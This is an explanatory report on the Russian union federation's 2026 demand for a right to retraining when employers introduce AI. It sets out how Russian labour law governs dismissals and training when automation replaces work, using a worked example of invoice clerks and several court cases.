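# Russian unions' demand for a right to retraining when employers introduce AI

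## What did Russia's largest union federation ask for in October 2026?

The Federation of Independent Trade Unions of Russia (FNPR, after its Russian initials) is the country's largest union body. In October 2026 its chair, Sergei Chernogaev, called for a right to retraining. He said that when an employer brings in robots, artificial intelligence (AI) or new equipment, its workers should learn to work with it. The federation has not published a draft law or a legal definition of this right, so what it is asking for depends largely on how one reads a short passage in a newspaper article.

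Chernogaev made the statement on 22 October 2026 in *К 2030 году более 50 процентов сотрудников потребуется повышение квалификации* (More than 50 percent of employees will need further training by 2030), an article in the Russian government's newspaper, Российская газета (Rossiyskaya Gazeta). He said the unions' task was to make the right to retraining "a full element of labour protection". If an enterprise introduces robots, AI or new equipment, he said, the employee must receive the knowledge needed to work in the changed conditions. He added that technology should change human work and free people from heavy, dangerous and monotonous operations, but should not "automatically" take away their jobs.

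Two of his terms are easy to misread in translation. "Labour protection" here is *trudovaya zashchita*, a loose phrase for the guarantees a worker can insist on. Russian labour law has a similar-sounding term, *okhrana truda*, which means safety at work. Chernogaev used that term elsewhere in the same article, in a list where training is a separate item, so he was probably not proposing to put retraining under safety rules. "Retraining" usually means preparing a worker for a different occupation, while further training updates skills for the present one, and the article itself treats the two as alternatives. Chernogaev called the right "retraining", but the knowledge he described, which an employee needs to keep working after the new equipment arrives, is closer to further training.

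### The chair's statement and the federation's decisions

The demand followed the unions' annual nationwide campaign for "decent work", which ran from 1 September to 9 October, according to PrimaMedia's *Социальное партнерство — гарантия достойного труда для всех* (2026). Around the end of the campaign, the federation held a forum in Sochi called "Trade Unions. XXI Century". Российская газета's *ФНПР* (2026) published Chernogaev's speech there on 11 October. He spoke mainly about the labour shortage, arguing that it ought to bring workers better pay, better conditions and a stronger hand in bargaining, and that employers ought not to respond by giving their existing staff more work. He proposed writing requirements on pay, workload, training, safety and social guarantees into agreements with employers, but his reported remarks did not link training to AI.

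On 19 October the business daily Vedomosti published an interview with him, Ведомости's *Сергей Черногаев* (2026), on shadow employment (work that employers keep off the books), the four-day week and the risks of using AI at work. The Rossiyskaya Gazeta article followed three days later. Much of it repeats the Sochi speech, including the list of things to write into agreements. The parts that are not in the forum report include the passage on AI and retraining and remarks on platform work. A day later Life.ru's *ИИ меняет правила игры* (2026) summarised the demand from that article and added nothing new.

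It is unclear whether this is the federation's position or only its chair's. The federation's formal decisions are easy to recognise. ФНПР's *О подготовке и проведении Всероссийской акции профсоюзов в рамках Всемирного дня действий* (2024), an executive committee resolution on the 2024 decent-work campaign, carries a date, a number and the name of the body that adopted it. Nothing similar accompanies the retraining demand, and the account of the Sochi forum in Российская газета mentions speeches but no resolution. A resolution would be unlikely at such an event. Шершуков delivered *Наступившее будущее и реформы в российских профсоюзах* (2024) at a forum of almost the same name in Sochi on 11 October 2024, and the organisers billed that one as an "intellect forum", a setting for talks about where the unions are heading.

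The federation had a better occasion for a formal decision in November, when its executive committee, General Council and 14th congress all met in St Petersburg on the 17th and 18th. A preview on 16 November, Санкт-Петербургские ведомости's *В Петербурге пройдет XIV съезд Федерации независимых профсоюзов России*, listed AI's effect on employment among the congress's topics, under the main heading of union research and education. The organisers wanted a scientific council, expert groups and support for young researchers, and they expected the findings to inform proposals for changing labour law. Псковское агентство информации's *Игорь Иванов стал участником съезда ФНПР в Петербурге* (2026) reported afterwards that the federation intends to strengthen the research behind its work and improve its system of union education. Delegates discussed how AI changes occupations and what employers require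 of staff, and agreed that unions need to understand the consequences in advance. The account does not mention a right to retraining, but it is short and comes from one regional delegation's press office, so it may have left out a resolution.

On this evidence, the October demand is Chernogaev's own statement, though he made it as head of the federation and spoke about what "the unions" must achieve. No governing body appears to have adopted it, and nobody in the federation has a mandate to negotiate a particular text.

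### The federation and its chair

The FNPR was founded on 19 September 1990, a year before the Soviet Union broke up, and took over most of what the Soviet trade unions had built. Those unions had administered welfare as much as they had bargained. They distributed social insurance money, and the new federation kept that role for a time, along with a say over dismissals and the automatic deduction of dues from wages. Managers belonged to the same unions as the people they managed. In the constitutional crisis of autumn 1993, the federation sided with parliament against President Boris Yeltsin, who then took the insurance funds away. The federation's first chair, Igor Klochkov, lost his post within days, and Mikhail Shmakov replaced him.

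Shmakov led the federation for three decades. Delegates elect the chair, and the contests were seldom close. In January 2011, after 17 years as chair, he won another term by 568 votes to 11, according to The Moscow Times' *Shmakov Still Union Head* (2011). He was the only candidate because his one rival, the chair of the State Duma's labour committee, had withdrawn two days before. Chernogaev, who comes from the northern coal town of Vorkuta, succeeded him on 29 October 2024 and had led the federation for almost exactly two years when he made the retraining demand.

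Membership has fallen throughout the federation's life. *Шанс. Старый и новый* (2020), in the union publication Солидарность, put it at 54 million in 1990 and about 20 million thirty years later. Российская газета's *Как современные профсоюзы отстаивают трудовые права работников?* (2026) put it at 18.6 million in July 2026, which is still very large by international standards. Not all of these members have jobs that AI could change, since the more than six million people under 35 whom Chernogaev counted in the unions include students.

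Three employees are enough to set up a primary union organisation, Chernogaev said in the same July interview. They choose a leader, join the union closest to their industry and notify the employer. Members pay one per cent of their wages in dues, most of which stays in the workplace organisation. Industry unions and regional union councils form the next level, and the congress, the General Council and the executive committee are above them. Regional councils choose delegates to the congress. In September 2026, the council in Pskov, a region bordering Estonia and Latvia, unanimously picked its own chair as a delegate, as Псковское агентство информации's *Заседание областного совета профессиональных союзов состоялось в Пскове* (2026) reported. More than 600 delegates attended the 12th congress in April 2024, according to *О задачах Профсоюза по реализации решений XII Съезда ФНПР*.

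The federation, though called independent, is close to United Russia, the ruling party. It supported the invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and left the International Trade Union Confederation that April, after several foreign unions had called for its suspension. But it has clashed with the government over social policy. In June 2018, after Shmakov had criticised the cabinet's plan to change the pension system, the cabinet kept him out of a meeting to which the federation's chair was normally invited.

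### Who makes labour rules in Russia

Unions, employers and the state make Russia's labour rules together, so a union chair alone cannot impose a duty on employers. Parliament passes the Labour Code, which sets the minimum for every employer, and the parties can agree on more. A collective agreement is a binding contract between one employer and its workforce, and a sectoral agreement does the same for an industry. Nationally, the unions, employers' associations and government negotiate a General Agreement every three years in the Tripartite Commission, a standing body that also discusses draft labour laws before parliament considers them. Yeltsin established the commission in 1992 and gave the federation nine of the fourteen union seats, which made it the state's main partner on the labour side from the start.

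The October statement came in the final months of the current General Agreement, which covers 2024 to 2026. In July Chernogaev had proposed adding a principle he calls "social sovereignty" to the 2027–2029 agreement. As he described it in Российская газета's *ФНПР предлагает утвердить принцип социального суверенитета* (2026), the country should develop its people's skills, health and social protection through its own institutions and stop copying foreign models. Common rules in the General Agreement would guarantee skills development and encourage employers to invest in their staff. He did not mention AI in that proposal. When he did mention it in October, he did not refer to the General Agreement by name. He pointed to "collective agreements and agreements" as the place for training terms, but in the part of the article about the labour shortage. The later passage on retraining names no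 legal instrument.

### Three ways to read the demand

Suppose an insurance company installs software that reads claims, leaving its clerks with much less to type. What would a right to retraining give them?

The right might give the clerks training for the jobs they keep, so the company would have to teach them to check the software's output and handle the claims it cannot read. It might also require retraining before any dismissal, so a company that wanted to cut some of the posts would first have to prepare those clerks for other work, perhaps in customer service. Or it might give the clerks a personal entitlement that outlasts the job, such as a training account they could spend on a course of their choice after leaving the company, whoever employs them next.

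Chernogaev's wording best fits training for a changed job. The employee is to receive knowledge "necessary for work in the changed conditions", which presupposes that the employee will still be there to do the work. The timing of the duty also supports this reading, because it begins when the employer introduces the technology, not when the employee receives a notice of dismissal.

Chernogaev did not say that dismissal without prior retraining should be unlawful, though his wording gives some support to that stronger claim. "Labour protection" would be an odd name for merely teaching people to operate new machines, which employers already have a reason to do. Protection suggests a danger, and the danger he mentioned is the loss of the job. Unions may well argue in negotiations that an offer of retraining is what makes a job loss considered rather than automatic. But an employer who weighed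 the alternatives and then cut the post could fairly reply that the decision was not automatic.

The case for a portable entitlement is weaker still. Chernogaev did call retraining a right, and elsewhere in the article he praised "professional longevity", by which he means the number of years a person can go on working in good health, with current skills and in demand. That idea does look beyond a single job. But the duty he described arises inside an enterprise and benefits its employees. Discussing platform workers, such as couriers who take orders through an app and are formally self-employed, he said that people should have safe conditions, social insurance, clear rules on pay, and the freedom to organise and bargain, whatever the form of their employment. He did not include training in that list, where a portable right to retraining would naturally have belonged.

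All three readings leave the same questions open, and the one with the most money at stake is who pays. The employee "must receive" knowledge, but the sentence doesn't specify who must provide it. The context suggests the enterprise, but a course funded by the state, or even by the worker, would also fit the literal wording. Besides course fees, someone has to cover wages for the hours employees spend studying instead of working.

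It is also unclear what would trigger the duty to retrain. "New equipment" could mean a robotic production line or a replacement forklift. The introduction of AI is harder to identify, because it often arrives as an update to a program the office already uses, with no purchase and no noticeable start date. Chernogaev did not say how large a change must be to trigger the duty, whether it covers everyone on the site or only those whose tasks change, or whether the training must come before the technology is put into use. He also did not say what happens to a worker who refuses the course or fails it.

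The October statement includes no consequence for an employer who ignores the right to retraining, such as a fine from the labour inspectorate, compensation, or an order to take a dismissed worker back. Workers need such a consequence to enforce the right. Until a law or an agreement sets one, the "right" describes what unions want employers to do.

The demand is not a ban on dismissals. Chernogaev did not ask employers to keep posts that technology has made unnecessary, or to get the union's consent before automating. A company could train its whole staff on a new system in March, cut a third of the posts in June, and still meet the central sentence's requirement. Whether the June cuts would be legal under existing Russian law is a separate question. The Labour Code lets an employer end contracts when it reduces posts or headcount (a redundancy dismissal), and in some circumstances when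 a worker refuses new terms that follow a change in technology or organisation (a changed-conditions dismissal). The October passage does not address either rule.

He did not object to automation as such, either. When discussing the labour shortage, he complained about employers who simply give their existing staff more work, and contrasted them with employers who invest in automation and modernisation.

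### What the federation said about AI before

Until October 2026, the federation's leadership had treated new technology mostly as a matter for schools, individual workers and the unions' own administration. In January 2025, three months into Chernogaev's chairmanship, a newspaper reporter in the Urals asked him about digitalisation and the unions' prospects. In the interview, published as *Председатель Федерации независимых профсоюзов России Сергей Черногаев высоко оценил работу свердловских коллег* (Батурин, 2025), he described "digital unions" whose members would join by smartphone, apply for events through a personal account and pay for sanatorium stays without visiting a bank. He did not mention jobs in that answer, though the question was about the future of the organisation.

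In July 2026, FNPR head Chernogaev connected skills with technological change, but he was discussing young people entering the labour market. In Российская газета's *Глава ФНПР Черногаев* (2026), he proposed continuous career guidance, internships that teach real skills, and dual education, which combines classroom study with work at a firm. When the same newspaper asked him a few days later what workers complain about most, he named overtime pay, bonuses and the calculation of holiday pay.

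RT на русском's *Профсоюзный лидер Черногаев* (2026) reports that Chernogaev told the news site NEWS.ru on 3 August 2026 that one cannot say any traditional occupation will disappear completely, although the demands on workers and the skills they need will change. This is consistent with his October remarks. Both times he described what economists call exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could perform or change, without predicting displacement, the loss of jobs to technology. Lenta.ru's *Российские профсоюзы не увидели в ИИ угрозы рабочим местам* (2026) reports that the federation's deputy chair, Nina Kuzmina, similarly told a round table in the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, on 30 November that AI takes over only routine operations and that whole occupations will not vanish.

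Between August and October, Chernogaev shifted the responsibility to act away from the worker. In August he advised workers to update their qualifications regularly, learn related skills and follow developments in their industry, and he recommended mentoring to pass experience on to the young. On that advice, a worker who fell behind would be mainly to blame. In October he treated the knowledge as something workers are owed when an enterprise decides to install the technology.

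## Can a Russian employer dismiss someone because AI now does the work?

A Russian employer can, in effect, dismiss someone because AI now does the work. If software makes a post unnecessary, the employer can abolish it and make the person holding it redundant, even though AI is not a listed ground for dismissal. The law regulates how the employer does this and what it costs.

Eleonora Kavshar, who chairs the State Duma's labour committee, was more reassuring at the round table of 30 November 2026. She said that people increasingly ask whether they can lose their jobs because of AI, and that the Labour Code contains no such ground for dismissal (*Депутат Кавшар*, Парламентская газета, 2026).

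Article 81 of the Labour Code lists the grounds on which an employer may end a contract, including the closure of the firm, redundancy, inadequate qualifications and various kinds of misconduct. Kavshar is right that replacement by AI is not on the list, but neither is a fall in sales or a new conveyor belt. These are reasons for cutting posts, and the legal ground for dismissal is redundancy. Kavshar came close to this point when she remarked that many small and medium-sized firms are counting on neural networks to "optimise" their staffing tables, the internal documents that list an employer's posts and their pay. A Russian redundancy normally begins with a change to the staffing table.

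### How far courts review the reason

Judges largely do not question an employer's business reason for cutting jobs. Under the Supreme Court's main guidance on labour disputes, Plenum Resolution No. 2 of 17 March 2004, employers make hiring, placement and dismissal decisions independently and on their own responsibility, to run the business efficiently. The Constitutional Court has repeatedly taken the same view. A company therefore does not have to prove that its AI system is cheaper or more accurate than the people it replaces. A guide to redundancy pay on the Chuvash government's website lists optimising work processes, economic difficulties and reorganisation as ordinary causes of job cuts.

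The employer must prove that the job cut was real and that it followed the required procedure. Courts compare the staffing tables from before and after the cut and look at whom the firm has hired since. A company that abolishes its invoice clerk post and a week later recruits a "document processing specialist" for the same duties will probably lose.

A job cut ordinarily counts as real even if the work continues, since an employer may divide the duties of an abolished post among the remaining staff. Giving those duties to software should be no different, though the 2004 guidance, last amended in 2015, predates the current use of AI in offices and does not cover it. The employer's position would be weaker if the software needed so much correction that the firm had to bring people back to do the old job under another title.

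### Redundancy dismissal, step by step

After ordering the cut and approving a new staffing table, the employer must choose whom to dismiss. If some posts of the same kind remain, Article 179 of the Labour Code gives workers with higher productivity and qualifications priority to keep their jobs. Personal circumstances matter only between workers who are equal on both. The employer must then favour, among others, workers who have two or more dependants, are their family's only earner, or were injured or made ill by their work for that employer. Later amendments added some relatives of people serving in the armed forces.

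That list also includes workers who are improving their qualifications on the employer's instructions while continuing to work, which gives them priority over otherwise equal colleagues. The advantage is small, and the employer decides whom to train. Training before a cut may matter more through its effect on the main test. If a firm installs an AI system and then measures productivity, the people who learned to use it early will look like the better workers.

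An employer may not dismiss a pregnant woman on its own initiative unless the whole organisation closes, and mothers of children under three have similar protection. The Supreme Court (Верховный Суд РФ) interpreted the pregnancy rule broadly in *Определение № 53-КГ26-1-К8* (2026). A hospital orderly had resigned, discovered after her last day that she had already been pregnant, and asked for her job back. Two higher courts rejected her claim because she had left by her own choice, but the Supreme Court sided with her. It also repeated an older clarification that an employer's ignorance of a pregnancy is no defence, which is the part of the ruling most relevant to a firm planning a redundancy.

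The employer must give each affected worker personal written notice, which the worker signs for, at least two months before dismissal (Article 180). If the worker consents in writing, the employer can end the contract sooner by paying the earnings for the rest of the notice period. The employer must also inform the workplace union in writing two months ahead (Article 82), and the state employment service within the same period under the 2023 Employment Law.

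Under Article 81 of the Labour Code, a redundancy dismissal is lawful only if the employer cannot move the worker, with their written consent, to other available work. The employer must offer every vacancy in the same locality that suits the worker's existing qualifications and health, including lower-ranking and lower-paid jobs. It must offer vacancies elsewhere only if a collective agreement, another agreement or the worker's contract requires it. The duty lasts until the final day of employment, so the employer must also offer suitable vacancies that open late in the notice period. Employers often lose redundancy cases on this requirement, usually because they failed to offer a vacancy.

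If the worker belongs to a union, the employer must also ask for the union's opinion under Article 373 by sending its elected workplace body a draft of the dismissal order and supporting documents. The union has seven working days to reply with a reasoned opinion. If it objects, the two sides have three more working days to consult. Ten working days after sending the draft, the employer may dismiss the worker even if the union still objects. The union can then complain to the labour inspectorate, which can order reinstatement if it finds the dismissal unlawful. The union can therefore delay a job cut and expose mistakes in it, but cannot veto it. Dismissing a union member without this consultation is unlawful.

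On dismissal, the worker receives severance pay of one month's average earnings (Article 178). A worker still unemployed after the first month can claim average earnings for the second, or for the part of it spent out of work. In exceptional cases, the employment service can award a third month if the worker registered within 14 working days of dismissal and the service found them no work in two months. The employer may pay a lump sum of two months' earnings instead of the second and third payments.

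Some employers used to calculate severance from the number of working days in the month after dismissal, so public holidays reduced it. A dismissed worker, Valentina Kormush, challenged the practice, and the Constitutional Court ruled that severance may not fall below average monthly earnings, according to the Lipetsk regional ombudsman's office.

### When a cut counts as a mass dismissal

If a decision to cut staff may lead to mass dismissals, the employer must inform the union and the employment service three months ahead instead of two. Each worker still gets two months' notice. Sectoral and regional agreements, rather than the Labour Code, set the thresholds for what counts as a mass dismissal.

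Where no agreement sets a threshold, employers and courts have relied on a government regulation of February 1993. Under it, a dismissal is a mass one when a firm with at least 15 employees closes, or when an employer cuts at least

- 50 people within 30 calendar days,
- 200 people within 60 days, or
- 500 people within 90 days.

In districts with fewer than 5,000 people in work, the threshold is met if one per cent of them lose their jobs within 30 days. Because all these thresholds count job losses within a fixed period, a company that replaces one department at a time with an AI system could cut several hundred posts over a year or two without reaching them.

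### Changed-conditions dismissal

The Labour Code mentions technology in one place, Article 74, which Kavshar's answer leaves out. Under this article, an employer may change the terms of a contract without the worker's agreement when changes in organisation or technology, such as changes in "equipment and production technology", make it impossible to keep the old ones. The employer must explain the reasons in writing two months ahead. If the worker refuses the new terms, the employer must offer any suitable vacancies. If there are none, or the worker declines them, the contract ends under Article 77.

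Severance in that case is only two weeks' average earnings. For someone on 80,000 roubles a month, this is a little under 40,000, whereas a redundancy costs the employer between 80,000 and 240,000. The legal test is stricter, though, because the court examines the employer's reason. Under Resolution No. 2, the employer must prove that the new terms resulted from a change in technology or organisation, and that they do not leave the worker worse off than the collective agreement allows. Poor sales figures are not a sufficient reason. A firm that has installed an AI system, however, can show the court a purchase contract and a description of the old and new processes, which is better evidence than most employers have.

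Article 74 protects the worker by not allowing the employer to change the labour function, meaning the work a person was hired to do, as defined by post, occupation or assigned tasks. An insurance company whose software reads claims overnight might move a clerk to an earlier shift or replace piece rates with a salary, but it could not turn the clerk into a sales agent without consent. It is less clear whether a clerk who used to type in claims and now checks the software's entries is still doing the same job. Much will depend on how broadly the original job description defines the work.

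To avoid mass dismissals, an employer may put staff on part-time work for up to six months, but must first ask for the union's opinion. Employees who refuse are made redundant with full severance pay.

### Dismissal for inadequate qualifications

A firm might also keep every post but start requiring AI skills and dismiss employees who lack them. Article 81 permits dismissal for inadequate qualifications, but only if a formal assessment (*attestatsiya*) confirms them. The employer needs written rules for the assessment and a commission to carry it out, which must include a representative of the workplace union if there is one. Here too, the employer must offer suitable vacancies and consult the union about its members. The code does not require severance pay or two months' notice for this kind of dismissal, so on paper it is the cheapest for the employer.

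This ground is also the least suitable for dismissing a whole department, because each case depends on one person's ability to do the job. Under Resolution No. 2, the court weighs the commission's findings together with the other evidence. Suppose an accounting firm installs a new system in March, gives its staff a manual and fails five of them in an April assessment. The five could argue that they never agreed to operate the system as part of their work, or that nobody could have learned it in a month. Both are good arguments, but a court would have to accept them on the facts. Article 81 does not expressly require the employer to train people before assessing them.

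### An example: 40 invoice clerks

A company in one city employs 40 invoice clerks at 80,000 roubles a month. It buys an AI system that reads invoices and enters them in the accounts. The company decides that 15 clerks are enough to handle the exceptions. The director signs the order and the new staffing table on Monday 11 January 2027.

Managers compare all 40 clerks on productivity and qualifications, set aside anyone the law protects, and choose 25. On Friday 15 January the 25 sign their notices, and the company writes to the union and the employment service. The earliest safe date for dismissal is Tuesday 16 March. For the clerks who are union members, the company sends the draft orders to the union on 24 February. The union has until 5 March to reply, and if it objects, the company can make its final decision from 12 March.

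Twenty-five dismissals fall below the 1993 threshold of 50. If a sectoral or regional agreement set the threshold at 20, the letters of 15 January would have to precede the dismissals by three months, and the company could not dismiss the clerks before the middle of April. The extra month would cost the company two million roubles in wages.

The company has nine vacancies. Three are for accounts assistants, two are in customer service and one is in the post room at 50,000 roubles. It must offer these six to each of the 25 clerks who could do the work, including the post-room job, which pays much less. It does not have to offer the post of tax manager, because none of the clerks is qualified for it. The other two vacancies are clerical jobs at a branch in another city, which it has to offer only if an agreement or a clerk's contract requires it. The company also does not have to consider whether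 a clerk could become a tax manager, or even a payroll specialist, after a course.

The table shows what the company pays after 16 March, assuming average earnings equal the 80,000-rouble wage. It leaves out pay for unused holiday, which the company owes in any case.

| Outcome | Calculation | Cost in roubles |
|---|---|---|
| Six clerks take the vacancies and the other 19 find work within a month | 19 × 80,000 | 1,520,000 |
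| All 25 leave and stay out of work for two months | 25 × 160,000 | 4,000,000 |
| All 25 leave and receive a third month's earnings | 25 × 240,000 | 6,000,000 |
| A court reinstates all 25 after eight months | 25 × 640,000 | 16,000,000 |

Making the clerks redundant lawfully would therefore cost between about 1.5 million and six million roubles. Wages during the two-month notice period add roughly four million, although the clerks are still working for that money. The company could spend less than 1.5 million only if some of the 19 resigned or agreed to leave on other terms, and the law sets no minimum payment for leaving by agreement. A clerk who later claims that the company forced them to resign has to prove it, as Russia's Supreme Court noted in the orderly's case.

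The last row of the table shows what a botched procedure could cost. According to BRACE Law Firm's *Reinstatement at Work in Russia* (2025), workers who believe a dismissal was unlawful can go to court or to the labour inspectorate, and a worker who wins in court gets the job back and average earnings for the time away. The eight months are realistic, since the orderly waited about that long for her first judgment, which awarded her 246,563 roubles in lost earnings and only 5,000 for moral harm. In the clerks' case, the court would deduct the severance already paid, and it is unlikely that all 25 would sue and win.

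None of the lawful figures is large compared with the saving. The 25 posts cost the company two million roubles a month in wages, so it recovers even the six million within three months after the clerks leave, not counting the price of the AI system. Severance at this level supports the clerks for a while but gives the company little reason to keep them.

### Russian rulings on automation

The clearest Russian case of a worker replaced by AI ended in her favour, though it settles less than the headlines suggested. The Preobrazhensky district court in Moscow ordered the company Alisa to reinstate Rozhnova, a category manager in its purchasing department. According to the news report *ИИ не пройдет* (2025), the company had introduced neural networks in 2024 that automated most of her functions. It offered her a shorter working day at lower pay, and when she refused, it ended her contract. The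 court also awarded her back pay, compensation for late payment and damages for moral harm.

OECD's *Russian Court Rules in Favor of Worker Replaced by AI* (2025), an AI-incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, appears to describe the same dispute and calls it a "landmark", which is too strong. Alisa told the court that it had dismissed Rozhnova for breaches of discipline, and the court did not believe it. The company did not argue that AI had made her post unnecessary, so the judgment does not establish that employers are barred from cutting a post because AI does the work. If the company had abolished the post, given two months' notice, offered her its vacancies and paid severance, she would have had a much weaker case.

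The offer of shorter hours was also doubtful. The code lets an employer impose part-time work to avert mass dismissals, and cutting one manager's job is far from a mass dismissal. Rozhnova was probably entitled to refuse and keep her old terms, although the report does not mention whether the court reasoned this way. Even if a higher court agreed, its ruling would not formally bind anyone else, since Russian courts do not follow precedent as English or American ones do.

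Other recent dismissal disputes involving AI concern how employees used it. In October 2026, *Уволили за нейросети, а теперь должны 1,2 млн* (Верстова, 2026) reported that a court in the Moscow region had found for a programmer dismissed over his use of neural networks. The court cancelled three disciplinary penalties and changed the official ground for ending his contract. A Moscow sales director went to court after her employer dismissed her for breaking trade secrecy rules, partly by uploading internal reports to the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, according to Meduza's *Moscow company fires top manager for uploading trade secrets to DeepSeek* (2026). Software had not taken over the job in either case.

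Ordinary redundancy cases are a better guide to what would happen to the 25 clerks. In September 2026 the Moscow City Court upheld the reinstatement of a school employee who had lost her job in a staff cut unrelated to AI, as the legal news agency RAPSI reported in *Суд защитил права незаконно уволенной по сокращению штата сотрудницы школы* (2026). Workers who win such cases generally do so because the employer broke a rule in making the cut.

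### Where a duty to retrain would fit

None of the steps above requires an employer to train a redundant worker. (The existing training duties are in a different part of the code.) If the federation wanted its right to retraining to help prevent dismissals caused by AI, the obvious place to add it is the duty to offer vacancies. At present the employer has to offer jobs that match the worker's existing qualifications. An amendment to Article 81 could extend this to jobs the worker could do after, say, a three-month course paid for by the employer. In the example, the company would then have had to consider its clerks for any payroll opening.

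An existing penalty could enforce this step, so it would need no new fine or inspectorate. A dismissed worker can already get the job back if the employer did not offer them a suitable vacancy, and the same could apply if it did not offer them training. But the step helps only where there is a vacancy to train for, so a company that is shrinking everywhere would have nothing to offer.

The law could also entitle the clerks to spend part of their two-month notice period on a retraining course, at full pay. This would not depend on the employer having vacancies, and it would suit people who are going to work for someone else. But two months is short for learning a new occupation, and a longer notice period would lead to a dispute over who pays the wages.

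Chernogaev's words are best read as meaning that people should keep their jobs and learn to work with the new system, and neither change would do much to achieve that. An employer has already decided which jobs to keep by the time it hands out redundancy notices. A duty to train people on the new system would have to apply earlier, when the employer introduces the technology and before it compares anyone's productivity or draws up a new staffing table. It would also have to cover the other two routes, so that an employer could not assess people on a system, or hold them to new terms because of it, until it had taught them to use it.

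## What retraining must an employer in Russia provide today?

A Russian employer that introduces AI usually has no legal duty to train its staff to use it. The Labour Code gives workers a right to training, but the employer decides whether they need any, except in occupations where a law or regulation makes training compulsory.

### A right that needs the employer's signature

Article 197 of the Labour Code gives workers the right to training and further professional education. Workers exercise this right by signing a contract with their employer (Labour Code, ГАРАНТ edition, 2022), but nothing obliges the employer to sign. Under Article 196, the employer decides whether to train staff "for its own needs". Collective agreements and employment contracts set the terms.

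Suppose one of the 15 invoice clerks who keep their jobs in the earlier example asks for a course on the new AI system, and her manager tells her to learn it from the help pages. She can cite Article 197, but the manager can cite Article 196 in reply, and a court would very probably side with the manager. Article 22 may help her a little, since it obliges employers to supply the equipment, technical documentation and other means that people need for their work. This should entitle her to a manual, but the article would have to be read very broadly to cover a course.

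She could not take a course on her own and bill the company, either. The Supreme Court ruled this out even for a worker who needed the training to keep his post. He was a ship's electromechanic employed by a military unit and had to renew his diploma periodically. He asked his commander for an advance and a place on the training schedule, got neither, paid for the course himself and sued for the money. The unit replied that it had no funds and trained people only at institutions it had contracts with. Two lower courts found for him, reasoning that a duty to train cannot depend on whether the employer has budgeted for it.

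The Supreme Court overturned both judgments and sent the case back. Its reasoning, according to Lyudmila Filyushchenko's *Проблемы применения законодательства о повышении квалификации работников* (2017), was that no rule lets workers choose when and where to retrain, even if the employer has a duty to train them, and none lets them recover the cost of a course they arranged themselves.

Filyushchenko, a lawyer at the Ural Federal University, concludes that the right in Article 197 is hard to use because it depends entirely on the employer. She mentions employers who dismissed people as ineffective after failing to train them for years. She proposes requiring employers to organise further training at regular intervals, for example every three years. Employers who failed to do so would repay the employment service for retraining the people they later dismissed. A fixed interval would avoid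 arguments about what counts as new equipment, which are likely under Chernogaev's version. But if a company installed an AI system a month after the last course, its staff could wait nearly three years for the next one.

### Where training is already compulsory

Under Article 196, employers must train people when a law or regulation makes training a condition of doing a particular kind of work. The main groups are:

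- health workers, who must update their qualifications every five years to go on practising;
- teachers, who are entitled to further training in their field at least once every three years;
- civil servants;
- staff responsible for transport security;
- some ships' crew, such as the electromechanic, who must renew their diplomas.

The employer pays, which for civil servants and most teachers and doctors means public money. Some medical employers have nevertheless made staff sign contracts promising to work for five years or repay their tuition, travel and the wages they received while studying. Filyushchenko considers such terms unlawful because an employer cannot demand a period of service in return for training it is obliged to provide.

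The state enforces these duties. The transport regulator ordered the company that runs Novgorod's port to train its transport security officer and his deputy. The company objected that both men already had suitable education, but in 2014 an appeal court upheld the order. In licensed industries, an employer with underqualified staff may also be breaching its licence. For some occupations, the right to further training is starting to resemble an enforceable claim, according to a legal article in the repository of RUDN University in Moscow. However, these rules mostly exist to protect patients, pupils and passengers, a reason that does not extend to clerical skills such as typing.

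Safety training is compulsory in every industry, and workers do not pay for it. Government Resolution No. 2464 of 24 December 2021 sets out the procedure and requires an extra briefing when a change in equipment or processes affects safety. New technology can therefore already oblige an employer to train workers, but only in safety. A factory that installs a robot arm must teach the people who work beside it how to avoid injury, but it does not have to teach them to program the arm. Installing software that reads invoices would not normally require a briefing.

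One small group has a right to retraining on redundancy. A 1996 law on orphans covers workers up to the age of 23 who were orphaned or grew up without parental care. An employer that cuts such a worker's job must pay for the vocational training they need and then find them work, in its own organisation or another. This is more than Chernogaev asked for, since he did not mention finding people new jobs.

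### Pay during training and repayment afterwards

When an employer sends workers on a course away from work, they keep their post and their average pay (Article 187). If the course is in another town, the employer also pays for travel on the same terms as for a business trip. These guarantees do not cover workers who enrol on their own initiative.

In return, the employer may ask the worker to stay for an agreed period. Article 57 allows an employment contract to include this term, and under Article 249 a worker who leaves early without good reason must repay the training costs in proportion to the time not served. For example, if the invoice company spent 60,000 roubles on a payroll course for a clerk who agreed to stay a year, she would owe 40,000 if she resigned without good reason after four months.

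Employers and workers can disagree about what counts as a training cost. The airline Donavia trained a pilot to fly the Boeing 737 in exchange for five years' service, and sued him when he resigned after two. The court did not count the wages he had earned as a trainee as a training cost. He also objected to paying for later courses, including emergency rescue and satellite navigation, which he said the agreement did not cover. The regional court sent the case back for a closer look at what the two sides had agreed.

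For longer training, a company can sign an apprenticeship contract (*uchenichesky dogovor*) with an existing employee or a job seeker. The contract must be in writing and state the qualification, the length of the training, the pay and how long the apprentice will work for the company afterwards. Employees can agree with the employer to study full-time or to combine the course with part-time work. Study may not exceed normal weekly working hours, and the company may not give apprentices overtime or send them on business trips unrelated to their training.

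Apprentices receive a stipend of at least the federal minimum wage (27,093 roubles a month in 2026) and separate pay for any practical work. For a clerk used to earning 80,000 roubles a month, the minimum stipend would be a steep cut. She could argue that the company sent her on the course and must therefore pay her average wage under Article 187. The company could reply that she agreed to study on other terms.

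An apprentice who finishes the course but, without good reason, does not take up the job or otherwise breaks the contract must return the stipend and reimburse the company's other costs (Article 207). Unlike Article 249, this rule does not mention reducing the debt for time already worked. In *Problemy zashchity investitsiy rabotodatelya v obrazovanie rabotnikov i lits, ishchushchikh rabotu*, a study of how labour law protects employers' spending on training, Novikova (2020) proposed amending both articles.

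Employers understandably want these terms, but the terms suit workers who choose to train for a better job more than those who are trying to keep up in their current one. A clerk who must learn a new system or risk failing an assessment cannot easily refuse a year's commitment.

### What workers' representatives can ask for

Article 53 entitles workers' representatives, usually the union, to information about staff training and about technological changes that alter working conditions. They may also submit proposals on these subjects and attend the meetings where management discusses them. A union at the invoice company could therefore ask what the AI system will do and which clerks will learn to use it, and propose a training plan.

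The article does not set a deadline for the employer's answer or require the employer to delay the purchase until the union has replied. The union may also have trouble with the phrase "working conditions", which Article 209, in the part of the code on safety, defines as the factors in the workplace and the work process that affect a worker's health and capacity to work. An employer could argue that software which changes a clerk's tasks, but not her desk, hours or workload, falls outside that definition. The union would do better to ask about training, since that part of Article 53 applies whether or not working conditions change.

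If the employer decides to train people, it must consult their representatives on the form of the training and the list of occupations it covers (Article 196). It must consider their opinion but need not follow it.

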